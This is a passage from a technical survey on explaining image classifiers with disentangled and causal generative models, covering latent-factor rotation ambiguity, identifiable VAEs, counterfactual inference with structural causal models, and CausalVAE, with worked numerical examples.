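The "and" classifier, for example, has two separate requirements, and we would like one factor for each. We assume that its boundaries are sharp, there is no noise, and the decoder's two columns are perpendicular and have length 1. The generated points then match the data perfectly at every rotation. The table gives the influence in bits for two of these decoders.

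| Directions of the two factors | $I(\alpha_1;Y)$ | $I(\alpha_2;Y)$ | $I(\alpha;Y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each points across one boundary | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 |
| Both turned by 45° | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.811 |

With the first decoder, each factor controls one requirement, and the two factors are equally important. With the second, $\alpha_1$ moves a point towards meeting both requirements, while $\alpha_2$ trades one for the other. A user of the second decoder would conclude that one factor matters five times as much as the other. Both descriptions are correct for their own factors, but only the first reveals the two requirements.

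The choice of axes is still open, even though O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' plots for this classifier seem to show a definite best pair of directions when $\lambda$ is moderate. The plots vary only the angles. If the columns can also change length, two columns of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart generate the same distribution as two perpendicular columns of lengths 1.22 and 0.71.

In the clothing experiment, rotating the two causal factors leaves their joint influence at 1.03 nats but can change the separate bars for $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. One bar may therefore be higher only because of the axes that training happened to reach.

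With a single causal factor $\alpha$, as for 3s and 8s, there is nothing to rotate within $\alpha$, but the noncausal factors $\beta$ can still rotate by an angle that depends on $\alpha$. Let $\beta'=R(\alpha)\beta$. For each value of $\alpha$, $\beta'$ is a standard Gaussian, so it is independent of $\alpha$, and the distribution of images and the influence stay the same. Suppose that $\beta$ contains thickness and slant, and that the angle is zero at $\alpha=0$ and 45 degrees at $\alpha=1$. If we increase $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and hold $\beta'$ at $(1,0)$, the loop closes, but the thickness falls from 1 to 0.71 and the slant moves from 0 to $-0.71$. In the actual experiment, thickness and slant stayed much the same, so training found a better solution, even though the rotated factors would give the same influence and distribution of images.

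### Ways to choose the axes

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' encoder treats the errors in different factors as independent, which can favour some axes over others. For example, with a linear decoder, an image might determine one factor to within a standard deviation of 0.25 and another to within 0.5, with independent errors. The encoder can represent these errors exactly. If we rotate the code by 45 degrees, the errors have a correlation of 0.6, which the encoder can't represent. The ELBO then falls by $-\tfrac12\ln(1-0.6^2)\approx0.22$ nats per image, so training would favour the original axes.

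But if the image determined both factors equally well, their errors would be independent at every rotation, and the encoder would not favor any one rotation. This happens with the "and" classifier when the columns are perpendicular and equal in length. Relying on the encoder therefore means assuming that the factors we want have independent errors of different sizes.

Experiments suggest that this preference is too weak to rely on. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. They used six kinds of VAE, all with this type of encoder, and 50 random seeds for each setting. On average, the kind of VAE explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. The kind of VAE and the strength of its regularisation together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the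 longer version of the study, reached the same conclusion with over 14,000 models on eight data sets. None of these models had an influence term, but an influence term doesn't choose axes within $\alpha$.

**Influence measured factor by factor.** We could replace the joint influence with $\mathcal C_{iu}$, the mean of the separate influences. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues mention that this might make the factors easier to visualise. For the "and" classifier, $\mathcal C_{iu}$ is 0.311 bits for the decoder with one factor per requirement and 0.270 bits for the rotated one, so the right decoder scores higher. But this assumes each factor we want affects the output by itself. For an exclusive-or of the two boundaries, the mean is zero when each factor crosses one boundary and 0.279 bits when both factors are rotated by 45 degrees, so we would choose the wrong axes.

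**Non-Gaussian factors.** If two independent factors are uniform between $-1$ and 1, rotating them by 45 degrees makes them dependent. When the first rotated factor is at its maximum, both original factors must be 1, so the second rotated factor must be 0. Independent component analysis (ICA), a method for separating mixed signals, uses this dependence to find the original axes, assuming that the factors are independent and the mixing is linear. If the decoder is unrestricted, the impossibility theorem applies again. Binary switches like those in Tran and colleagues' model can't be rotated either. But we could replace the second of two fair, independent switches with one that is on when the original two differ, and the new pair would also be fair and independent.

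**Labels and other side information.** Khemakhem and colleagues' *identifiable VAE* uses an additional observed variable $u$, such as a class label or the time of a recording. In its prior, the factors are independent given $u$, and their distributions change with $u$. If the factors have variances 4 and 1 for label A, and 1 and 4 for label B, a rotation of 45 degrees would give them a correlation of 0.6 for label A and $-0.6$ for label B, but the prior requires them to be uncorrelated for each label. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the ambiguity remains when the factors are Gaussian and only their means change with $u$. For example, if all the variances are equal, a rotated model fits just as well.

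When both the means and the variances change, their theorem identifies the factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. It requires that different codes give different noise-free images, and that the means and variances vary in enough ways across $2n+1$ values of $u$, where $n$ is the number of factors. The model for 3s and 8s has eight factors, so it would need 17 values of $u$, but the digit label has only two. The writer's identity might work as $u$ if we knew it.

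In a test on simulated data with five factors and 40 values of $u$, the identifiable VAE recovered factors whose average correlation with the true ones was above 0.95. An ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover the true factors. Khemakhem and colleagues later withdrew their claim that the proof covers discrete observations, so the proof does not apply to images whose pixels are either black or white.

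This approach also complicates causal explanations because $I(\alpha;Y)$ may no longer equal the information flow. The factors are independent given the label but usually not overall, since the label affects several of them.

### Constraints on how factors change the image

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, consider what can identify concepts without any labels. They start with a trained encoder that turns an image into a vector $e$, and look for a matrix $M$ whose rows are the directions of the concepts. If $z$ contains the true factors, the method succeeds when

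$$Me=PSz,$$

where $P$ changes the order of the factors and $S$ rescales them. This is only possible if $e$ is an invertible linear function of $z$, which they assume throughout.

They adapt two classical results, for principal component analysis (PCA) and ICA, and add two methods of their own:

| Method | Assumption about the factors | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | The encoder represents them by perpendicular directions of equal length |
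| ICA | Independent, at most one Gaussian | None beyond the linear encoding |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | None | Each factor changes different pixels |
| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | None | Factors change the image in perpendicular directions, and their relative effects vary |

PCA and ICA fail when the factors are correlated, as they often are. In one example from Leemann and colleagues, a standard image classifier mistakes a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, because most photographs of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds. An explanation has to separate darkness from the object, but ICA can't do this by finding independent factors, because the two usually occur together.

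DMA and IMA instead constrain how pixels change when a factor changes slightly. Under DMA, two factors must not affect the same pixel in the same image, although the pixels each one affects may differ between images. Under IMA, two factors may affect the same pixels, but the products of their effects on each pixel must sum to zero. For example, thickening a vertical stroke darkens the pixels on both sides, while moving it to the right lightens those on the left and darkens those on the right. The products on the two sides have opposite signs and cancel, so these factors satisfy IMA but not DMA.

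The extra condition for IMA is that the relative strength of the factors' effects must differ between at least two images. This excludes a form of the rotation problem. If the left and right halves of a sky always affected the image equally strongly, the method couldn't distinguish them from other mixtures, such as the upper and lower halves. Both methods also require an encoder that ignores any change in the image that the factors couldn't have caused.

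Leemann and colleagues first tested the theory on two artificial data sets for which they could calculate everything exactly. In line with the theorems, only DMA recovered the factors when four bars each affected separate pixels equally strongly, and only IMA did when a single bar changed in colour, width and position.

They then used Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered scenes with six factors, and made two of them correlated. They scored each method from 0 to 1, where 1 means each discovered direction predicts exactly one true factor and vice versa. For a $\beta$-VAE with correlated floor and background colours, the original axes scored 0.497, ICA 0.574, IMA 0.617 and DMA 0.641. Across four kinds of VAE and three pairs of factors, DMA had the highest score in 11 of 12 cases. In the other case, a FactorVAE with correlated orientation and size, DMA lowered the score from 0.712 to 0.556.

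Another experiment used a classifier with a six-dimensional internal representation. The two correlated factors ranged from 0 to 1, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them, so a smaller $s$ means a stronger correlation.

| Method | No added correlation | $s=0.2$ | $s=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.238 |
| ICA | 0.652 | 0.311 | 0.409 |
| DMA | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.435 |

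ICA was much better than DMA without added correlation, but worse with it. No method scored close to 1, even though the scenes are simple and the number of factors was known. On photographs of birds, DMA found understandable directions, including one from black to white birds, but there are no true factors to compare these with.

These results don't transfer directly to the causal factors of a generative model. A VAE's decoder is usually nonlinear, and the loop, thickness and slant of a digit all affect the same pixels, so DMA's main assumption is false for them. That assumption suits the strokes of letters better. One could still train O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' model as usual and then rotate $\alpha$ to make the factors' effects on the image as close to perpendicular as possible. This wouldn't change the joint influence, but a stated rule would determine the axes instead of the random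 seed. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) also defines factors by their effects on the observation.

### Comparing several training runs

When we don't know the true factors, we can at least train the model several times with different random seeds and check whether the learned factors agree. For 3s and 8s, five runs would take about three hours at the speed Verhoeven and colleagues measured.

Khemakhem and colleagues' measure for comparing recovered factors with true ones also works for comparing two runs. We encode the same images with both models, calculate the correlation between every factor in one and every factor in the other, ignoring signs because reversing a factor is harmless, and pair up the factors to make the average correlation as high as possible.

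A high average correlation between runs can be misleading when there are only a few factors. If two runs learn the same pair of independent causal factors but rotate them by a random angle, the correlation after pairing averages 0.90 and can't fall below 0.71. A value of 0.9 would therefore be no evidence that the two runs chose the same axes.

A useful second test is to predict each causal factor in one run from all the causal factors in the other, using linear regression. If the prediction is accurate but the paired correlations are well below 1, the causal factors as a group capture the same information in both runs, but their individual axes differ. If the prediction is also poor, the group itself may vary between runs, or the factors in the two runs may be related nonlinearly.

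Even when all the runs learn the same factors, the cause could be a shared bias. If the training method favors factors with independent errors, it does so for every seed, whether or not those factors match the classifier's separate requirements. When the runs learn different factors, it is hard to choose the best one. Locatello and colleagues found that neither reconstruction error nor the ELBO reliably identified well-disentangled models. Settings that had worked well on a different data set and a different measure of disentanglement did at least as well as a random choice of model in only 54.9% of trials.

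If the causal factors are stable only as a group, it is better not to name them individually. With two causal factors, we can decode a grid of images that varies both at once and colour each image by the classifier's output. Rotating the factors rotates the grid but keeps the same images next to each other, so the "and" classifier's two boundaries would be visible whichever axes the model learned.

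## How is an explanation computed when the factors cause one another?

Labels remove most of the freedom to rotate the factors. If every training image comes with a measured thickness, and the decoder takes thickness as an input, that input is unlikely to become a mixture of thickness and slant. But labelled factors often influence one another, so before changing one we have to decide how the others should respond. A structural causal model can determine this if the user can supply its graph.

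### Three steps to a counterfactual

Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, altered the MNIST digits so that thicker strokes were also brighter. Here is a simplified version of their model, with an invented score for a classifier:

$$\text{intensity}=0.8\cdot\text{thickness}+\text{noise},\qquad\text{score}=\text{intensity}-0.5\cdot\text{thickness}.$$

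Take a digit with thickness 1 and intensity 1, which has a score of 0.5. To find out what the score would have been at thickness 2, we follow Pearl's three steps:

1. *Abduction*: infer the noise from what we observed. Here it is $1-0.8=0.2$, so this digit is slightly brighter than its thickness predicts.
2. *Action*: set thickness to 2, ignoring whatever normally determines it.
3. *Prediction*: keep the noise and recompute everything that thickness affects. Intensity becomes $1.6+0.2=1.8$, and the score becomes $1.8-1=0.8$.

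The image has a noise term too, which covers everything that the labelled factors leave out, such as the writer's style. An encoder $e$ infers it from the image $x$ and its factors $a$. The decoder $g$ then combines it with the recomputed factors $a'$ to produce the counterfactual image,

$$x'=g\big(e(x,a),\,a'\big),$$

which we give to the classifier.

### Total and direct effects

If we had raised the thickness but held the intensity at 1, the score would have fallen. The table compares the possible changes.

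| Change to the digit | Thickness | Intensity | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | |
| Thickness raised, intensity responds | 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Thickness raised, intensity held fixed | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Only intensity raised | 1 | 1.8 | 1.3 | +0.8 |

The *total effect* of the extra thickness is +0.3. It answers the question "what would the classifier have returned if the writer had used a thicker pen?", so it is the number we need to predict how the classifier will treat thicker handwriting. The *direct effect* is −0.5. It tells us whether the classifier responds to thickness itself, as opposed to the brightness that usually comes with it. A developer who wants to know which features a classifier relies on needs the direct effect. (It is direct only relative to the listed factors, since thickness still reaches the classifier through the pixels.)

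A factor can have a total effect on the score even when the classifier doesn't use that factor. If the score were just the intensity, raising the thickness by 1 would raise the intensity, and therefore the score, by 0.8, but the direct effect of thickness would be zero. Someone who saw only the total effect might try to reduce a sensitivity to thickness that the classifier doesn't have.

In this example, the direct effect and the effect through intensity add up to the total because the score is a sum. If the score were thickness times intensity, the total effect would be +2.6, while changing thickness alone would give +1 and changing intensity alone +0.8. The remaining 0.8 comes from changing both at once, so it cannot be attributed to either factor alone.

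### A network for each variable

Pawlowski and colleagues replace each equation of the structural causal model with a neural network. For thickness and intensity they use *normalising flows*, which are invertible networks, so running one backwards gives the noise exactly. For the image they use a conditional VAE, whose decoder takes the thickness, the intensity and a code $z$ as input.

A VAE isn't invertible, and decoding $z$ doesn't quite reproduce the original image. They treat the leftover pixel differences as part of the image's noise and keep them as well. With the fixed pixel variance that they use, the counterfactual image is

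$$\tilde x=x+\mu(z,\text{new factors})-\mu(z,\text{old factors}),$$

where $\mu$ is the decoder's average image. We decode the same code twice and add the difference to the original, so details that the VAE would blur stay in place. In O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' sweeps, by contrast, every image comes straight from the decoder.

Since Pawlowski and colleagues wrote the program that generates the data, they could compute the correct counterfactual for each digit. They raised the thickness by 2 and measured the average error per pixel for three models.

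| Arrows in the model | Error |
|---|---|
| None between the factors and the image | 41.6 |
| From thickness and intensity to the image | 31.8 |
| The same, plus one from thickness to intensity | 17.6 |

The model without arrows left the image unchanged. The model in the middle row thickened the stroke but did not change its brightness. Its images would be right for a direct effect, but the test was for the total effect.

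Comparing the models' overall fit would not have revealed this mistake, because the model in the middle row, which had the wrong graph, fitted best. Its bound on the joint log-probability of the images and factors was −5,526, compared with −5,693 for the model with the correct graph. The correct model predicted intensity from thickness better, but by less than one nat, and the difference in the image term was much larger.

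Pawlowski and colleagues also modelled brain scans, using age, sex, brain volume and the volume of the ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities. In the model, raising a person's age shrank the brain and slightly enlarged the ventricles, while changing the brain volume directly had the opposite effect on the ventricles. Nobody can observe the true counterfactual for a scan, but they suggest that a second scan of the same person a few years later could approximately check the counterfactuals for age. They don't explain a classifier in either experiment, but others have since used their model to do so.

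### Redrawing the factors that change

A year earlier, Parafita and Vitrià had used a known causal graph to explain a classifier, but without abduction. They train a small network for each labelled factor, which takes the factor's direct causes and returns a probability distribution. After an intervention, they resample the factors it can affect and keep the rest. For the digit above, they would set thickness to 2 and draw new noise for the intensity. The score would average 0.6, a change of +0.1 instead of +0.3, because the digit would lose its original extra brightness.

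They leave out abduction because the noise in their networks is only a device for drawing samples, and keeping it can make the answer depend on details of the sampling code. Suppose an object is a cube, a sphere or a cylinder with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an intervention changes these to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A program can choose the shape by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and seeing whose interval it falls in. If the intervals are in the order cube, sphere, cylinder, keeping the number turns 60% of cubes into spheres and none into cylinders. If the order is cube, cylinder, sphere, it turns 60% of cubes into cylinders and none into spheres. Redrawing the shape avoids this, but the result then describes an average over similar pictures rather than one picture.

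They needed no generative model for their experiment because the 3D Shapes data set contains 480,000 rendered scenes covering every combination of six factors. They could look up the image for any counterfactual and adjust its brightness. For the misclassified picture described earlier, they drew 100 counterfactuals for each value of each factor and averaged the classifier's scores. The picture's floor hue was between 0.2 and 0.4, and a hue between 0.6 and 0.9 would have corrected the output.

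Photographs do not come with a catalogue like this. Parafita and Vitrià considered two existing image editors, Fader Networks and AttGAN, but found that image quality dropped as more attributes changed at once. This is a serious drawback when factors cause one another, because one intervention can change several of them.

### Changing one concept and keeping the rest

In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) measure the average causal effect of a concept on the classifier's output. They hold the other concepts fixed, so they do not need a causal graph. Because they assume that the other concepts do not respond, this is an average direct effect. The user needs labels for the concept and the class, and a generative model that can change that concept without changing the others. Goyal and colleagues point out that no model can do this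 for mutually exclusive concepts.

A conditional VAE can be used to estimate a concept's effect in two ways. The decoder-only version draws a latent code from the prior, decodes it with and without the concept, and compares the classifier's outputs for the two images. The version with an encoder infers the code of a real image, decodes it with the concept label flipped, and compares the classifier's output for the new image with its output for the original.

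To test these estimates, they trained classifiers on data in which the concept was much more common in one class. In the first data set, the class was the orientation of a bar and the concept was its colour. In the second, they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. They could edit these images directly, so they knew the true effect. The third data set contained celebrity faces, with gender as the class and blonde hair as the concept. The last column of the table compares images that have the concept with images that don't, without any intervention.

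| Data (concept in 99% of one class, 1% of the other) | Reference effect | Decoder only | With encoder | No intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, colour | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Faces, blonde hair | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

Comparing images without intervening overstates the effect every time. The decoder-only estimate is close to the true effect for the bars and the rooms, but the estimate from the version with an encoder is only about half the true effect. When 99% of the horizontal bars and 50% of the vertical ones were red, the version with an encoder gave an estimate of 0.04, while the true effect was 0.39. Goyal and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps the code also stored the colour, so the decoder kept some of the old colour after the label changed. A code drawn from the prior would not have this problem. On a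 fourth data set, of coloured digits, both versions were within 0.005 of the true effect.

The face result is weaker evidence because nobody knows the true effect, so the reference comes from StarGAN, another image editor. Goyal and colleagues calculated the reference in the same way as the encoder version, which could account for some of the agreement between the two.

They propose two checks for users who don't know the true effect. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless concept should have none. For the coloured digits, changing the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of 0.2, and changing a meaningless concept had an effect of 0.003. An estimate that fails either check is probably badly wrong, but passing both doesn't show that it is right.

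### Explaining a classifier of faces

*Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) carries out all three steps, but replaces the VAE with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. It adds an encoder to infer the noise from an image. The method, ImageCFGen, did about as well as Pawlowski and colleagues' model on thick and bright digits, with a larger median error for thickness (0.41 against 0.25) and a smaller one for intensity (10.7 against 12.5).

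They then explained a classifier that predicts whether a celebrity's face is labelled "attractive". To measure bias, they changed attributes and subtracted the share of images that lost the label from the share that gained it. Giving people brown hair and pale skin changed the output for 18.6% of images, and 94.2% of these changed to "attractive". The bias is therefore $0.186\times(0.942-0.058)=0.164$. Brown hair without pale skin gave only 0.041, so skin colour was responsible for most of the change. When they ranked attributes by average effect on the output, pale skin had the largest positive effect and baldness the largest negative one.

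In this experiment the attributes do not affect one another, so the total and direct effects are the same. In an appendix, Dash and colleagues repeat the analysis with a graph in which youth affects grey hair. They mention that such effects matter for a classifier of chest scans. Age may change the relative size of a patient's organs, so a scan that shows the same patient at another age has to show those changes too. They excluded gender from the explanation because they could not define a causal graph for it that was free of social bias.

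Dash and colleagues also retrained the classifier to return similar outputs for an image and its counterfactual. The bias for black hair and pale skin fell from 0.159 to 0.032, while accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.3%. But their own generator produced the counterfactuals for both the retraining and the measurement, so we can't tell whether the classifier became equally fair to real people with different skin colours.

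An average effect doesn't show whether an attribute was needed for a result or would have been enough to produce it. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) measures these separately. The *necessity* of an attribute is the probability that an image with the attribute and a positive output would lose that output if we removed the attribute. Its *sufficiency* is the probability that an image with neither the attribute nor a positive output would gain a positive output if we added the attribute.

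For example, suppose a classifier returns 1 for anyone with a hat or glasses, and that half of all people wear a hat and half wear glasses, independently. Removing a hat changes the output only if the person has no glasses, so the necessity of a hat is 0.5. Adding a hat to someone with neither always changes the output, so the sufficiency of a hat is 1. The average causal effect of a hat is 0.5, a single number that doesn't distinguish necessity from sufficiency.

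Alipour and colleagues use a pretrained GAN, StyleGAN2, whose training data need not match the classifier's. A small additional network learns to change an image's latent code so that an attribute classifier detects the gain or loss of an attribute, while keeping the code close to the original. On 200 generated faces, increasing youth or heavy makeup was most sufficient to change the label from "not attractive" to "attractive". Faces already labelled "attractive" were most likely to lose that label when baldness or a moustache was increased.

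Alipour and colleagues assume in their calculations that the six attributes are independent, but in the generated images, other attributes sometimes change along with the intended one. They present this as a sign of realism. If adding makeup also makes a face look younger, though, the sufficiency of makeup includes some of the effect of youth. This would not be the total effect of makeup either, since makeup doesn't make anyone younger. They acknowledge that the method doesn't separate the attributes well, and leave direct and indirect effects to future work.

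### Thickness or brightness?

In *Causal Generative Explainers Using Counterfactual Inference*, Taylor-Melanson, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024) again use the thick and bright digits, and explain a classifier of all ten digits with both Pawlowski and colleagues' VAE and Dash and colleagues' GAN. They object that Dash and colleagues' importance score works only for binary attributes and binary classifiers, and that Parafita and Vitrià do not compute counterfactuals in the standard sense because they skip abduction. They propose three explanations of their own.

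One explanation shows how the important pixels change as a factor varies. When a digit became thicker, the classifier needed fewer of its pixels to recognise it. Taylor-Melanson and colleagues attribute this to intensity, because their model also makes thicker digits brighter and raising the intensity alone had a similar result. So they found a total effect of thickness, but suspect that little of it is direct. They could have tested this by raising the thickness while holding the intensity fixed, since their generative models can produce such images.

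Another explanation ranks the factors. For each combination of factor values, Taylor-Melanson and colleagues generate four images in different styles and average the classifier's outputs. They then divide the credit among the factors with SHAP, the game-theoretic method behind DeepSHAP. Slant and thickness ranked as the most important factors, ahead of intensity. The calculation changes the factors without following the arrow from thickness to intensity, so thickness gets no credit for the effect it has through intensity. The two explanations therefore account for thickness differently, even though they use the same generative model.

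The last one is a counterfactual explanation in the sense that it searches for a different output. It gradually changes the digit label given to the decoder until the classifier returns the desired class. One measure compares how closely the result resembles the desired class and the original class, and values below 1 mean it is closer to the desired class. A search that used the classifier's gradients scored about 0.65, while one that used only the predicted class scored 1.11 with the GAN and 1.24 with the VAE. Two methods from an existing software package scored 1.54 and 2.89.

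The table summarises what each method requires and measures.

| Method | Generative model | What the user must have | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parafita and Vitrià | None; looks images up | Labelled factors and their graph | Total, with affected factors redrawn |
| Goyal and colleagues | Conditional VAE | Labels for concept and class | Direct, averaged |
| Pawlowski and colleagues | Flows and a conditional VAE | Labelled factors and their graph | Total (on images, not a classifier) |
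| Dash and colleagues | GAN with an encoder | Labelled factors and their graph | Total |
| Alipour and colleagues | Pretrained GAN | A classifier of the attributes | Unclear if attributes change together |
| Taylor-Melanson and colleagues | VAE or GAN with an encoder | Labelled factors and their graph | Total for pixels; no arrows followed for ranking |

### Counterfactual images since 2025

Newer work has replaced these generators with diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) adds a form of abduction meant to preserve the identity of the person or object in the image. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) applies the three steps to a diffusion model that generates images from text. Both methods are designed to improve counterfactual images, not to explain a classifier. One could give their images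 to a classifier and calculate the same effects as before, but more realistic images would not correct errors in the causal graph.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) explains a classifier by looking for small pixel changes that would make it detect a tumour it missed. It uses counterfactuals because explanations that mask parts of a scan are less helpful when the classifier detected no tumour. Its causes are pixels, so it needs no graph of age, brain volume or disease, and avoids the risk of a wrong one. However, it can't show what the classifier would have returned if the patient had been older.

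### Can one image reveal its noise?

We found the digit's noise by subtracting 0.8 from 1, which is valid only if the equation for intensity is correct. Another equation can fit the same data and give a different counterfactual. Suppose the noise is symmetric around zero, and the true equation adds it when thickness is below 1.5 but subtracts it above. The distribution of intensity at each thickness is the same as before, so neither observations nor experiments on thickness could distinguish the two equations. But at thickness 2 our digit would have an intensity of $1.6-0.2=1.4$ and a score of 0.4, so the total effect would be −0.1 instead of +0.3.

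The usual answer is plausible because nobody would expect a pen to behave like this. Dash and colleagues acknowledge the problem and address it by assuming a restricted family of equations, such as linear ones with Gaussian noise. Pawlowski and colleagues warn that their flexible networks may not determine counterfactuals uniquely. *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models* (Poinsot, Leite and colleagues, 2024) reviews the assumptions and guarantees of such models even when the graph is known.

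Both equations give an average total effect of +0.3 over many digits that start at thickness 1, because the noise averages to zero. A global explanation can therefore be correct even if the local explanations it averages are wrong.

### A hidden common cause

Suppose writers who press hard make strokes both thicker and brighter, and nobody recorded the pressure. If thickness by itself raises intensity by 0.3 per unit, the data could show intensity rising by 0.8 per unit of thickness, with the other 0.5 due to pressure. A model fitted to the data would give a total effect of $0.8-0.5=+0.3$. The true effect of a thicker pen would be $0.3-0.5=-0.2$, so the explanation would have the wrong sign.

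Data collection can create similar correlations. Parafita and Vitrià made brightness depend on the hues of the floor and the wall, then discarded every picture that was too bright or too dark. Among the remaining pictures, a high floor hue tended to go with a low wall hue, although neither affects the other. They knew this because they had designed the data, so they left out an arrow between the two hues. Adding one to account for the correlation would imply that repainting the floor changes the wall's hue.

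### Reversing one arrow

Now suppose that intensity affects thickness, perhaps because bright ink spreads on the paper. Setting the thickness to 2 then leaves the intensity at 1, and the total effect is −0.5 instead of +0.3. The direct effect is the same for both graphs.

| Change | Effect | If thickness affects intensity | If intensity affects thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness from 1 to 2 | Total | +0.3 | −0.5 |
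| | Direct | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Intensity from 1 to 2 | Total | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| | Direct | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The figures for the reversed graph use the equation thickness = 0.8·intensity + noise. If both factors are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, the two models fit the data equally well, so we could not determine which total effect to report from any number of digit images.

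A user who is unsure of the arrow can still report the direct effects, since these depend only on the classifier's output for each combination of thickness and intensity. But the decoder must be able to produce those combinations. A digit with thickness 2 and intensity 1 is 0.6 dimmer than the original equation predicts. With the variances above, this is one standard deviation of the noise, so the training data would contain many similar digits. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the digit would be six standard deviations from the prediction, and the training data would almost certainly contain none like it.

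## Can the causal graph among latent factors be learned?

Methods that trace how one factor affects another need a causal graph, and so far the user has had to supply it. A wrong arrow can reverse the sign of a total effect, so it would help to learn the graph from data. Researchers have done this under strong conditions, either with a label for every concept in every image or with binary factors that each affect enough separate pixels. But most of their models don't include a classifier, so the learned graphs describe the data and can't explain a classifier unless one is added.

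### Why a shadow needs more than independent factors

*CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses pictures of a pendulum with a light shining on it. The position of the light and the angle of the pendulum determine the shadow's position and length.

A VAE with independent factors needs only two coordinates for these pictures, one for the light and one for the pendulum, because these determine the shadow. It could reproduce every picture, but no coordinate would control the shadow alone, so we could not find out whether a classifier responds to the pendulum or to its shadow. If we gave the shadow its own independent coordinates, most codes drawn from the prior would combine a pendulum with a shadow it cannot cast, and the training data would contain no such pictures.

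A *causal layer* avoids both problems. It keeps a coordinate for every concept but computes these coordinates from independent noise using a structural causal model, so changing the pendulum also moves the shadow.

### The causal layer

Let $z$ contain the $n$ factors, and let $A_{ji}$ be the strength of the arrow from $z_j$ to $z_i$, with 0 for no arrow. Yang and colleagues' layer makes each factor a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own noise:

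$$z=A^\top z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

To solve for $z$, subtract $A^\top z$ from both sides, which gives $(I-A^\top)z=\varepsilon$. If the graph has no loops, we can number the factors so that causes come before their effects. Then $A^\top$ has non-zero entries only below the diagonal, so $I-A^\top$ has determinant 1 and an inverse:

$$z=(I-A^\top)^{-1}\varepsilon.$$

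Take thickness as $z_1$ and intensity as $z_2$, with an arrow of strength 0.8 from the first to the second:

$$A^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.8&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (I-A^\top)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Noise of $(1,\,0.2)$ gives a thickness of 1 and an intensity of $0.8+0.2=1$, the same digit as before. To set the thickness to 2, we replace the first equation with $z_1=2$, and the intensity again rises to 1.8. To set the intensity to 2, we replace the second equation with $z_2=2$. This deletes the arrow from thickness to intensity, and the thickness stays at 1.

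The layer by itself doesn't help us learn the arrows. An ordinary VAE could generate exactly the same images by passing $\varepsilon$ directly to a decoder that first multiplies it by $(I-A^\top)^{-1}$. By the same argument, a model with any other acyclic $A$ can generate these images if it has a suitable decoder. This is another form of the rotation problem, and Yang and colleagues solve it with labels.

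### Learning the arrows from labels

Every training image comes with a label $u_i$ for each concept, such as the measured length of the shadow. The training loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\text{ELBO}+a\,H(A)+b\,l_u+c\,l_m,$$

where the weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive. The ELBO rewards reconstruction, as usual, and has two divergence penalties. One keeps the noise close to a standard Gaussian, and the other keeps each factor close to a Gaussian centred on its own label.

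The term $l_u=\mathbb E\|u-\sigma(A^\top u)\|^2$ measures the error in predicting each label from the labels of its direct causes in the graph $A$, where $\sigma$ is a logistic function for binary labels. The term $l_m$ measures the same kind of error for the learned factors, using a small nonlinear function for each factor and a mask derived from $A$ that hides everything except the factor's direct causes.

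With these terms alone, each label could predict itself, or two labels could predict each other. The acyclicity term rules this out:

$$H(A)=\operatorname{tr}\big[(I+k\,A\circ A)^n\big]-n,\qquad k>0.$$

Here $A\circ A$ squares every entry, so positive and negative arrows can't cancel. When we multiply the matrix by itself, a diagonal entry exceeds 1 only if some path of arrows leads from that factor back to itself. $H(A)$ is therefore zero for a graph without loops and positive otherwise. For two factors with arrows of strength 0.8 and 0.5 in opposite directions and $k=1$, $H(A)$ is $2\times0.8^2\times0.5^2=0.32$. Because $H(A)$ changes smoothly with the arrow strengths, gradient descent can remove a loop gradually instead of searching through the possible graphs, of which there are 543 for four factors.

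After training, we can also use the masked functions to intervene on a factor. We set the factor to a new value in the input to the mask, and the factors it directly affects change in the output. As Yang and colleagues describe it, one pass updates only these direct effects. If we changed the first factor in a chain of three, the third would still be computed from the old value of the second, so updating the third would take another pass.

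### Does the method find the direction of an arrow?

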